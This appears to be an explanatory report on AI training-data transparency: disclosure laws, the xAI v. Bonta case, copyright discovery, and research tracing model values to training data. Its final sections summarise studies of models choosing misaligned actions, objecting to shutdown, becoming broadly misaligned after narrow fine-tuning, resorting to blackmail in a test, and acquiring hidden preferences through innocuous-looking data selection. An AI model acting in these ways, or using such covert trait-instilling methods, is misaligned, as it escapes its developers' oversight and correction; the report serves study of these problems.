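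*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) makes this difficulty a general objection to membership inference. Estimating how often a test wrongly flags data as used in training requires knowing how the model would have behaved without that data, which outsiders can't observe. Even articles that a publisher held back at random may not provide a fair comparison, because other websites may discuss the published ones. Banaei and colleagues could avoid the objection because they controlled the training run. The objection seems correct for a closed model and articles that are already online, so membership inference may give a publisher grounds for suspicion but shouldn't settle a dispute on its own.

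### What open data makes possible

When a developer publishes its training corpus, searching it is far more reliable than inferring what it contains. Banaei and colleagues needed to make sure before their experiment that OLMo 2 had not already trained on their documents, so they searched all 8.3 tebibytes of its published training data for shared passages of at least 40 words and removed 156 candidate documents. Anyone with enough storage could repeat that search. It can miss paraphrases and short excerpts, but its matches need no statistical interpretation.

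The Allen Institute for AI offers OLMoTrace, a tool that finds passages in the training data that match parts of a model's answer word for word. Users can then read the documents containing those passages. A match proves that the text was in the corpus, but not that the document caused the answer, since the documents that influence an answer are often not the ones that match its wording. No outsider could build such a tool for a model whose developer keeps the corpus secret.

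Open data can also have poor provenance. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers, audited more than 1,800 public datasets. Jia and colleagues report that over 70 per cent omitted licence information, and that error rates exceeded 50 per cent where datasets did give a licence. These problems arose because people copied and combined data without passing on its terms, not because of confidentiality clauses. Developers who build on public collections inherit the mistakes. Publishing a corpus lets other people find such errors, but somebody still has to trace each source and correct the record.

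### The case for confidentiality

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep parts of a data deal secret. Finding out which sources improve a model takes expensive experiments, and a developer that published its exact data mixture would give competitors the results for free. Sellers worry that buyers who know where the data came from could go directly to those sources next time. Defined.ai, for example, requires buyers to acknowledge that its data is a trade secret and that it spent substantial resources compiling it. These concerns justify keeping the details from competitors, but they are a poor reason to leave a buyer unable to confirm that the people in a dataset agreed to be included.

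Privacy is a better argument for secrecy about some works. Even a list of clinics and dates might be enough to identify patients in case reports on a rare disease. ContentX forbids its buyers to re-identify anyone in its data, but a public audit file could defeat that protection. The argument is weak for newspaper articles and published books.

The existence of a deal can also be commercially sensitive. A developer that licenses thousands of radiology reports is probably planning a medical product, and would not want competitors to know a year early. Once the product is on sale, this reason for secrecy mostly disappears.

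Sellers may want secrecy to protect their position in other negotiations. The *New York Times* licensed its work to Amazon while suing OpenAI, and a low published price could have helped OpenAI argue for low damages. But an auditor can trace provenance without knowing the price. Simon (2024), in *We need clarity about the deals between AI companies and news publishers*, accepts that companies are entitled to keep their terms secret, but argues that regulators and researchers then can't assess the wider effects of the deals. He adds that small AI companies that don't know what data is worth may overpay, or decide to scrape it instead. If they scrape, price secrecy indirectly makes provenance worse.

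Confidentiality can also improve the records. The full provenance file that Tokmakov recommends lists material the seller removed because it might infringe someone's rights. A seller that expected the file to become public would risk lawsuits by writing it honestly, and might keep a vaguer record or none. That is a strong reason not to publish the whole file, but it doesn't apply to the supplier's name, a general description of the works or a statement of whether the developer may train on them.

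## What do disclosure laws and courts force developers to reveal?

California and the European Union both require AI developers to publish a summary of their training data. Neither requires them to publish their data deals or a list of the works they used. Copyright lawsuits have revealed much more detail, mostly about books that developers copied without a contract.

### California's AB 2013

AB 2013, a California law in force since 1 January 2026, covers generative AI systems that developers have released or substantially modified since the start of 2022 and offer to Californians, even for free. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on its website. Section 3111 of the California Civil Code lists twelve topics for the summary, and six of them bear on data deals:

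- the sources or owners of the datasets
- whether the developer purchased or licensed them
- whether they include material protected by copyright, trademark or patent
- whether the developer cleaned or modified them, and for what purpose
- when the developer collected the data
- when the developer first used it

A developer can answer the question about purchases and licences with just "yes". The demand for "sources or owners" looks stronger, but a developer might argue that "news publishers" is a source. The law firm ECJ notes that lawmakers chose a high-level summary instead of a "description of each dataset", recognising that too much detail could show competitors what a model learned from. The firm still thinks that one summary of all the datasets arguably conflicts with the law's text and purpose if it omits who owned or supplied each one. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's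 AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, reported in January that California's Attorney General had issued no guidance on how much detail a summary needs.

AB 2013 also sets no penalty of its own. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, expect the Attorney General to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A novelist could sue too, but she would have to show that she lost money because the developer failed to disclose something, not because it trained on her book.

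### The EU's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires a public summary from every provider of a general-purpose AI model, including those that give their models away. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form. It covers pretraining and post-training, but not content that a model only retrieves. The required detail depends on where the data came from:

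| Source | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Name and link |
| Smaller public datasets | General description |
| Data licensed by rightsholders or their representatives | Yes or no, and whether it is text, images, video or audio |
| Other private datasets | Names if already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Scraped websites | Names of the crawlers, dates, and the top 10 per cent of domains by amount of content |
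| User data | The products or services it came from |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated it |

The Commission requires developers to disclose little about licensed data, on the grounds that the rightsholders are parties to the agreements and so already know about them. That is true of a newspaper that signed a contract, but not of a freelance photographer whose pictures are in the newspaper's archive, or of an author whose work a collecting society licensed together with thousands of others. The template treats deals with such representatives the same as deals with the owners themselves.

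The thresholds also let developers leave many sources unnamed. A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3 per cent of all the public datasets used for that type of content. If a developer takes 8 trillion tokens of text from public datasets, the threshold is 240 billion tokens. The 196,640 pirated books in the Pile would come to about 20 billion tokens if they average 100,000 each, so the developer would not have to name a separate dataset of that size. Likewise, a developer that scraped 5 million domains would have to list 500,000 of them, and a small blog would probably be among the other 4.5 million. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell owners on request whether they scraped a particular domain.

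The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but it won't check whether the developer used a particular work. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025.

So far, the Commission seems to have focused more on other matters than on the data summaries. It first used its powers in late August, when it asked leading developers for information about cybersecurity, safety and copyright compliance, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the incidents at AI laboratories as the first real test of the rules.

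### What a supplier can learn from the summaries

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September 2026, the day before the model entered the EU market. The template's question about licensing agreements with rightsholders has two boxes, yes and no. OpenAI added a third, "Other", and ticked it. It named no partners, but explained that its partnerships may include rights to display a partner's content, access to non-public material such as archives, or both.

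Suppose a newspaper has a contract that lets OpenAI both display its articles and train on its archive. The newspaper can't learn from the summary whether OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on the archive, and its freelance photographers can't even learn that the deal exists. The owner of a cooking forum with no contract gets slightly more useful information, because the summary names OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, which the owner can then block. The summary also lists Common Crawl as a source, but not which of its many dated versions OpenAI used. The template requires a list of scraped domains, but OpenAI gave only categories, such as "community and general-interest sites".

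OpenAI's dates are also hard to reconcile. The EU summary dates the crawling from roughly March 2013 to May 2026, but OpenAI was founded in 2015. In its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, the company says it started collecting data in about 2018. The earlier date may refer to someone else's crawls or to the age of the oldest pages. Either way, a website's owner can't tell when OpenAI copied the site.

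OpenAI's California summary covers all its systems in five short paragraphs. It mentions "data that we partner with third parties to access" without making clear whether OpenAI bought or licensed any data. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) does list licensed datasets among its sources, but the only company it names under "Sources and Owners of Datasets" is Inflection AI itself. Shen and colleagues found Anthropic's filing more detailed than OpenAI's or Google's, though still too general to protect anyone's copyright or personal data. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects many other developers to model their summaries on OpenAI's and Anthropic's, so vague answers may become standard.

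In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab reported on the EU summaries of training content it could find by early August. It graded 38 of them, building on the grading framework in its peer-reviewed paper *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). Most summaries got a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. The lab believes that another 20 models should have had a summary and didn't, and it found only one summary from a Chinese developer. The grades involve some judgement, but it is easy to check the lab's finding that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled.

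Enforcement does seem to have affected whether developers publish summaries at all. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, when the rules already required a summary at release. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before the Commission could start issuing fines. The summary for GPT-5.5 is dated 29 July.

### Do the laws require enough?

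Shen and colleagues argue that data transparency laws have three gaps. The specification gap is the difference between what a law requires and what it would have to require to achieve its aims. The enforcement gap arises when nobody makes developers comply or checks their answers. The impact gap remains if accurate information still doesn't change what developers do.

To assess the specification gap, they distinguish several levels of disclosure. Developers can describe a dataset or the supply chain behind it, including vendors, licences and contracts. They can also give access to the data itself. Membership access lets someone check whether a particular document was in the training data, subset access provides a sample, and full access provides all of the data. The table applies these levels to some questions people might want the laws to help them answer.

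| Question | Disclosure needed | AB 2013 | EU summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer use personal information? | Description of the data | Required | Partly required |
| Did it license any data? | Description of the supply chain | Required | Required |
| What did the licences permit? | Description of the supply chain | Not required | Not required |
| Did it train on my book? | Membership access | Not required | Not required |
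| Is the data representative of people like me? | Large sample or full access | Not required | Not required |
| What did the people who labelled the data earn? | Description of the supply chain | Not required | Not required |

The claim that the laws require too little disclosure is correct for copyright. Under the AI Act, one purpose of the summary is to help rightsholders enforce their rights, and an author can't do that without knowing whether a developer used her book. The Commission replies that the Act calls only for a summary, which lawmakers wanted to be "generally comprehensive" and not "technically detailed". That may be a fair reading of the Act, but it means that lawmakers themselves required too little.

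The claim is weaker for large websites. A major publisher could look itself up if developers published the domain lists that the template already requires, so the problem there is enforcement. The claim is also weaker for a customer who only wants to avoid products trained on personal data, since California requires developers to disclose whether they used any. OpenAI says some of its data "may include personal information", which is enough to put that customer off but doesn't help anyone choose between developers who all give the same answer.

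Shen and colleagues use food labels to illustrate the enforcement gap. In 1994, US regulators sampled products and found that 48 per cent misstated their vitamin A and C content, and they later gave up random sampling. AI developers have a stronger reason than food makers to be vague, because an honest summary could help a copyright owner sue them. California's maximum penalty for one disclosure violation is $2,500, less than the roughly $3,000 per book that Anthropic paid to settle with authors and publishers. A court could increase the total penalty by counting many violations, but a copyright owner could also claim many infringements.

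Food labels are another example of the impact gap. After a US law required companies to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because overstating was less risky than leaving it out. Google's California statement is similar. It covers everything from advertising to Gemini, and its warning that datasets "may include or reference" protected material is almost certainly true but commits Google to nothing.

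Voluntary disclosure hasn't filled these gaps. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by a Stanford-led team, scores developers out of 100 on how much they publish about their models. The average score was 40 in the December 2025 edition, down from 58 the year before, though new questions and newly included companies probably account for part of the drop. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The scores cover more than training data, but that was one of the subjects on which companies revealed least. This edition came out before AB 2013 took effect, so it can't show whether that law has helped.

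### xAI v. Bonta

xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok (since renamed SpaceXAI), sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It argued that the law violates the US Constitution in several ways.

#### Trade secrets

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property without compensation, and trade secrets can count as property. xAI described its datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law (1)* (2025). It argued that the state would destroy that value without compensation if it made xAI publish details about the datasets.

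Sokhansanj explains that this claim depends partly on whether xAI could reasonably expect confidentiality when it assembled the data. xAI has a point here, because AB 2013 applies to models released before the law existed. But xAI must also show that the law forces it to reveal something secret. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries without apparent difficulty. If the state accepts summaries as general as OpenAI's, it is hard to see what xAI would lose.

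#### Free speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Much depends on how strictly the judges review the law:

- Under strict scrutiny, which xAI wants, California would need a compelling interest and a law closely fitted to it. Few laws pass.
- Under intermediate scrutiny, which courts often apply to commercial speech, the state needs a substantial interest and a law that advances it without restricting much more speech than necessary.
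- Under the most relaxed standard, which California wants, the state may generally require companies to disclose factual and uncontroversial information about their products if it has a reasonable purpose.

California says the summaries help people compare AI systems and judge where their biases or limitations might come from. xAI replies that the law compels it to speak about how it builds Grok. It also argues that terms such as "high-level summary" and "dataset" are too vague for a company to know what it must publish, according to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*. The vagueness complaint seems the fairest of xAI's arguments, because lawyers still disagree about whether a developer must name its suppliers.

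#### The refusal of an injunction

xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped California from enforcing the law against it while the case continued. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law (1)* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the AI industry. xAI had described what disclosure might do to developers in general, but California's lawyers say that it has never identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

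As the law firm Jones Walker points out, Bernal held only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief. The ruling did not decide whether AB 2013 is constitutional.

#### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In its opening brief it called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026) reported in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. It later added that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. Outside groups supported California. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes its own brief, which argues for a relaxed standard because the information helps users make decisions. A group of AI researchers argued that undisclosed data can conceal personal information, illegal material and test questions that inflate a model's scores,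 according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026).

The judges heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, found no decision as of 28 November. Until the judges rule, the law remains in force and the case in Bernal's court is on hold.

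California's best defence is that AB 2013 requires only general descriptions, and xAI has already posted a summary that lists broad categories such as public internet data and third-party material. But the more convincing this defence is, the less useful the law is to data suppliers. If California wins because its law reveals no secrets, developers will have good reason to keep their summaries general.

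Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that if xAI wins on broad free speech grounds, the ruling could also endanger AI safety disclosure laws in California, Illinois and New York. A ruling based only on trade secrets would probably do less damage. California's AI safety law, SB 53, already lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish, and lawmakers could add a similar exception to AB 2013. The judges could also let California enforce some parts of AB 2013 and block others. In November, the Ninth Circuit let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*.

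### What lawsuits have revealed

Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that current mandates leave the practices, standards and reasons behind AI systems hidden. Lawsuits can uncover some of these through discovery, when each side must give the other relevant documents and answer questions under oath. A confidentiality clause doesn't normally exempt a contract from discovery. Instead, judges issue protective orders that limit who may see sensitive material and what they may do with it.

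Two rulings from June 2025 show that discovery can reveal much more than a public summary. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup wrote that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. It later spent many millions of dollars on printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. Anthropic's public training notice describes such material as "physical texts". Alsup also wrote that an executive Anthropic had hired to obtain books contacted major publishers about licences, then let the conversations lapse.

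In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria wrote that Meta's staff had discussed spending up to $100 million on book licences. The staff found that publishers generally didn't hold the right to license books for AI training, because authors had kept it. After the matter reached Mark Zuckerberg, Meta used books from the pirate library LibGen. This suggests that a deal with some publishers would not have given Meta valid permission to use the books.

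The public learned some of this only because Chhabria refused in January 2025 to let Meta black out large parts of its court filings. He found that the company wanted to avoid bad publicity rather than to keep useful information from competitors.

Plaintiffs suing OpenAI have examined its training data directly, but under tight restrictions. In 2024, OpenAI agreed to let lawyers for a group of authors inspect the data in a secure room, on a computer without internet access. Later that year, lawyers for the *New York Times*, which brought a separate suit, told the court they had spent more than 150 hours searching the data and that OpenAI's engineers had then erased some of their results, apparently by accident. Searches for matching text can also miss paraphrases and, as Shen and colleagues point out, translations.

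Discovery has revealed less about signed licences than about copied books. Copyright owners' lawyers want to see the licences because evidence that developers pay for training data helps show that unpaid copying deprives owners of income. But protective orders commonly let only the lawyers and their experts see commercial contracts, and forbid anyone to use them outside the case. A newspaper's lawyers could learn what OpenAI paid a rival but not tell the newspaper's own negotiators. When a case ends, these orders usually require each side to return or destroy the other's confidential documents.

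Settlements can stop disclosure before a trial. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement ended the *Bartz* case a few months before the trial was due. It gave authors a searchable list of about 480,000 works. This comes closer to letting authors check whether a work is in the training data than anything California or the EU requires. However, the list covers only books that Anthropic downloaded from two pirate libraries and that met conditions such as timely copyright registration. It doesn't show which of them Anthropic trained on, and it leaves out everything the company scraped, scanned or licensed.

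OpenAI has tried to prevent laws that would make developers reveal similar information without a lawsuit. In December 2025, its copyright policy counsel urged California lawmakers not to require developers to tell copyright holders whether their works are in a training set, as Wu (2025) reported in *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus*. He pointed instead to the company's growing cooperation with copyright holders, including its contract with the Associated Press. A contract can help the owner who signs it, but when *Folha* settled its lawsuit against OpenAI by signing one, other Brazilian publishers lost the chance to learn from that case what OpenAI had copied.

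## Can a model's values be traced to its training data, and does secrecy prevent it?

Disclosure laws and copyright lawsuits mostly concern whose work a developer used. They give little help in explaining why a model favours one side of a political question, refuses a request or resists being shut down. Researchers can now often identify the training stage at which a model acquired such a tendency, but tracing it to particular documents is much harder. Some tendencies come from data that shows no sign of them, even to a careful reader.

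### Where values can come from

Pretraining text contains many opinions and moral arguments, and a lot of writing about AI, some of it about machines that turn on their makers. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate demonstrations, which are requests paired with good answers that people or another model wrote. Preference data and reinforcement learning usually follow, and what the model learns from them depends on how people, reward models or language models with written instructions judge the answers.

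Written principles reach the model through these other sources. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values the company wants its models to have. Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses the document directly in training, including to produce synthetic data and rank responses. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI also uses it internally as a shared framework for training and evaluation.

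An early version of Anthropic's constitution became public because a user extracted it from a model. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts that in late 2025 the user, Richard Weiss, got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its own values. The text was not in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives at the start of a conversation, so it had apparently come from training. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed this, and in January 2026 the company released the full constitution, which runs to more than 35,000 tokens. Weiss obtained the text without access to training records, but he needed Askell's confirmation to rule out that the model had made it up.

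Even a complete set of principles doesn't show how the developer applies them. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Zvi reports that an OpenAI researcher gave assurance that the published Spec is the full final version, but also said that training uses additional details, which OpenAI will add to the Spec in time. Outsiders also can't see the synthetic answers and rankings that a developer produces from its principles and uses to train the model.

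### Which stage matters most?

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of pretraining text by building four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in the text about AI in their pretraining data. They then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one aligned with its developers' wishes and one not. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

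| Text about AI in pretraining | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus 1% about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus 1% about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The extra documents depicted situations like those in the article scenarios, with nearly 3,000 documents per scenario, so the 9 per cent partly reflects training on similar situations. But the team wrote no documents for the textbook scenarios, and the improvement there was just as large. The improvement also persisted after both models went through the same post-training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless conduct, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI then chose misaligned actions 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary web text.

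The stories about misbehaving AI had a less predictable effect. After post-training, the model trained on more of them was better aligned than the one trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in later training. An auditor who found thousands of such stories in a corpus therefore couldn't assume that they had made the finished model worse.

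Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, asked models 550 questions on 11 contested topics at many points during post-training, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. When they fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the average probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38. Nearly all of that change came in the first 9 per cent of training. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers, hardly changed the probability of a neutral answer but raised the probability of a supporting one by 0.15.

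The datasets leaned the same way. Of the relevant examples the team sampled, 72 per cent in WildChat were neutral and 67 per cent in Alpaca were supportive. The datasets' makers wanted to teach models to follow instructions, but the answers also contained political stances. WildChat's neutrality probably comes from GPT-3.5, which wrote many of its answers and tended to avoid taking sides.

Training on two popular preference datasets changed the models' stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect minimal, which seems too strong, since one of the three algorithms they tried raised support on climate change by 0.27. But they argue convincingly that the effect was generally small because the better and worse answers in these datasets differ mostly in style, and so carry little information about which stance to favour. The team then made 9,453 pairs of answers that took opposite sides.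 With these, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the pairs without a separate reward model, raised support for immigration by 0.53. PPO, a reinforcement learning method with a penalty for moving far from the fine-tuned model, had almost no effect.

The same pattern appears in commercial models. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* compares the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The two sets of versions handled moral dilemmas and harmful requests very similarly, and cheated on a programming task at very similar rates. The paper does not extend this finding to other companies' models, and the comparison can't separate the effect of supervised fine-tuning from that of pretraining.

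The order of training matters too. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on mixtures of answers from two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, to survey questions on which the groups disagreed. All five training sequences they tried exaggerated the imbalance on the topics in the training data, so a model trained on 70 per cent Democratic answers sided with Democrats more than 70 per cent of the time. Asking the models to reason before answering reduced the exaggeration.

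They also tried to undo a preference that a model already had. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture worked from every starting point. DPO on a balanced mixture changed the models little, and a strongly partisan model needed a clear majority of opposing answers to become even-handed. An auditor who saw only the last, perfectly balanced dataset would expect a neutral model, but the model could be very partisan.

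### Attributing a trait to training examples

Experiments on whole training stages can't identify which examples in a dataset caused a trait. Researchers can use influence functions for this, starting from one of the model's answers. In its 2023 study, Anthropic translated a model's objection to being shut down into Korean and Turkish, and found that the English passages behind the original answer also influenced the translations, considerably more so in larger models. The source of a trait may therefore be in a different language from the answer that reveals it.

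However, a single answer describes a trait poorly. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fine-tuned model that recommended violent revenge and added remarks about identity checks, privacy and free speech law. The ordinary calculation traced this answer mainly to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. Those examples may well have made the exact wording more likely, but they don't explain why the model recommended violence.

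Kowal and colleagues therefore change the query. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, written a here. Some traits correspond to a direction, v, in these activations, and the model shows more of the trait when its activations point further that way. In the influence formula, they replace the query's loss with the strength of the trait:

∇[v · a(q, θ)]ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z, θ)

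A negative result means removing example z would weaken the trait, so the example had strengthened it. For the revenge answer, this version identified examples about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

The researchers checked the rankings by retraining Qwen2.5 7B on four datasets that each mixed ordinary examples with misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or faulty mathematics. A language model scored how "evil" the retrained models were, from 0 to 100. Removing the examples ranked highest by the new method reduced the score more than removing those ranked highest by ordinary influence functions. Training on the full insecure code dataset produced a score of about 1, while training on only its top-ranked examples produced scores about ten times as high.

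#### Persona vectors

A cheaper measure comes from *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues. A persona vector is a direction in the activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as evil or sycophancy (a tendency to flatter the user). The measure compares an answer in the training data with the answer the model would have given anyway:

score = v · [a(training answer) − a(model's own answer)]

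Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8), the activations for the training answer are (2, 1), and those for the model's own answer are (1, 0.5). The training answer's activations extend 2.0 units along the trait direction and those of the model's own answer extend 1.0, so the score is the difference, 1.0. If the model already gave equally evil answers, the score would be zero, because it would learn nothing new from the example.

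Kowal and colleagues show that this score is a simplified version of theirs that ignores the curvature of the loss. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with the full method, 142 with the simplified one, and 57 when they also left out the model's own answer. A developer can calculate the simplified score before any fine-tuning, so it is useful for screening data from a new supplier. But the faster scores were less reliable when the data had little obvious connection to the trait. For the faulty mathematics, the fastest one sometimes failed completely to identify the harmful examples.

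On OpenAssistant, a real collection of conversations that volunteers wrote, the score that needed the least compute did best. A model trained on only the 5 per cent of examples rated safest by this score followed instructions as well as one trained on the full dataset, and its evil score was 0.8 instead of 2.3. Both evil scores are very low on a scale of 100, so the practical gain in safety was small.

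All these methods require someone to name the trait in advance. A vector for evil won't reveal that a dataset teaches a preference for one political party, and a developer that doesn't think to look for such a preference won't build a vector for it.

### When narrow training has broad effects

Even an auditor who knows what a dataset teaches may not foresee its effect on the model. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure computer code, gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

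In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect with other kinds of bad advice. They generated 6,000 requests in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. When someone asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtle mistakes caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. A mechanic reviewing the car advice might miss some of the errors, and would have no reason to expect the others to make a model suggest crimes.

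Reinforcement learning can have the same result without any bad examples for an auditor to read. Wang and colleagues trained the reasoning model o3-mini on ordinary questions, using a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers, and the model also became broadly misaligned in several of the fields they tried. An auditor would have found the cause in the grader's instructions and the answers it rewarded, which a developer might not keep.

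The likely explanation is that the model had already learned to imitate unpleasant characters. Wang and colleagues identified a pattern of activations in GPT-4o that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of such characters in four open-weight models. The models' developers don't publish their pretraining data, so the team searched a million web documents from an open corpus instead. The documents that most strongly activated the relevant patterns included descriptions of villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces.

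They then tried to cause misalignment by training on this material. After training on lightly edited documents, Gemma 3 27B gave misaligned answers at most 4.6 per cent of the time, and nearly a third of its answers were incoherent. When it was trained instead on new questions and answers that GPT-4o mini wrote on the same themes, the rate was 10.4 per cent, with much less incoherence. When GPT-4o mini started from random documents, the rate was 4.0 per cent. The themes clearly contributed, but so did the question-and-answer format or something about text written by a model.

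Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing character to the assistant's role instead of creating a new one. In that case, a fan site about villains and a dataset of bad medical advice would both be causes of the same misconduct, and a score for either one alone would be misleading. Because the models' training data was secret, the researchers had to use a substitute corpus. They could identify the kind of text that might have shaped the models but couldn't confirm that the models had trained on any particular document.

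### When the data looks unrelated

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, is a harder problem for anyone who reads training data. A researcher tells a "teacher" model that it loves owls, has it continue lists of random-looking numbers, and discards any reply that contains anything but numbers. A "student" model trained on these numbers may then name the owl as its favourite animal.

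Researchers disagree about how often this happens in normal training. Many fine-tune models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose rank determines how many independent changes it can make. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found the strongest effect at intermediate ranks and none when all the weights were trained, and concluded that the effect is a fragile product of LoRA. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) disputes this. It adjusted the learning rate separately for each rank and found that the effect grew steadily as the rank fell. With about 26,000 lists from a teacher that loved cats, a student with a rank-1 add-on named the cat 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a student whose weights were all trainable.

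Feng and colleagues have the better evidence, because they produced the same effect in other ways. Penalizing large changes to the weights strengthened the effect, and so did using more data. Training all the weights could also transmit the preference, but required orders of magnitude more examples. This is only partly reassuring about frontier models. Their developers can afford to train all the weights, but they also use far more synthetic data than these experiments did.

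The effect extends beyond lists of numbers. In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary requests, and software removes every answer that seems to reveal its preference. People and language models can often find subtle traces in the remaining answers, so reading them carefully may help. It would help less with logit-linear selection, which selects pairs of answers from an existing preference dataset without changing any text. The method keeps the pairs for which a hidden instruction most increases the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. If that gap is normally 0.2, and telling the model that it loves owls widens it to 0.5, the pair scores 0.3. Training on the highest-scoring pairs can give a model a love of owls, even though the people who wrote and rated the answers did not intend this.

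In a preliminary experiment, Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, changed which animals models named as their favourites without using a teacher. They generated uniformly random numbers and trained models to predict them, but left selected numbers out of the loss so that the models didn't learn from them. The most effective numbers differed between models, and even between versions of one model that started from different random seeds, so nobody could compile a general list of suspicious numbers. An auditor with the complete dataset would see only random numbers, because the preference came from the choice of which ones to skip.

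#### Traits that survive filtering

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes a similar difficulty with a commercial model. Gemini sometimes doubts that the year is 2026 and sometimes resorts to blackmail in a highly contrived test. The team fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 requests with answers from different teacher models. Both traits appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, and largely disappeared when the answers came from the models that the open Olmo project used.

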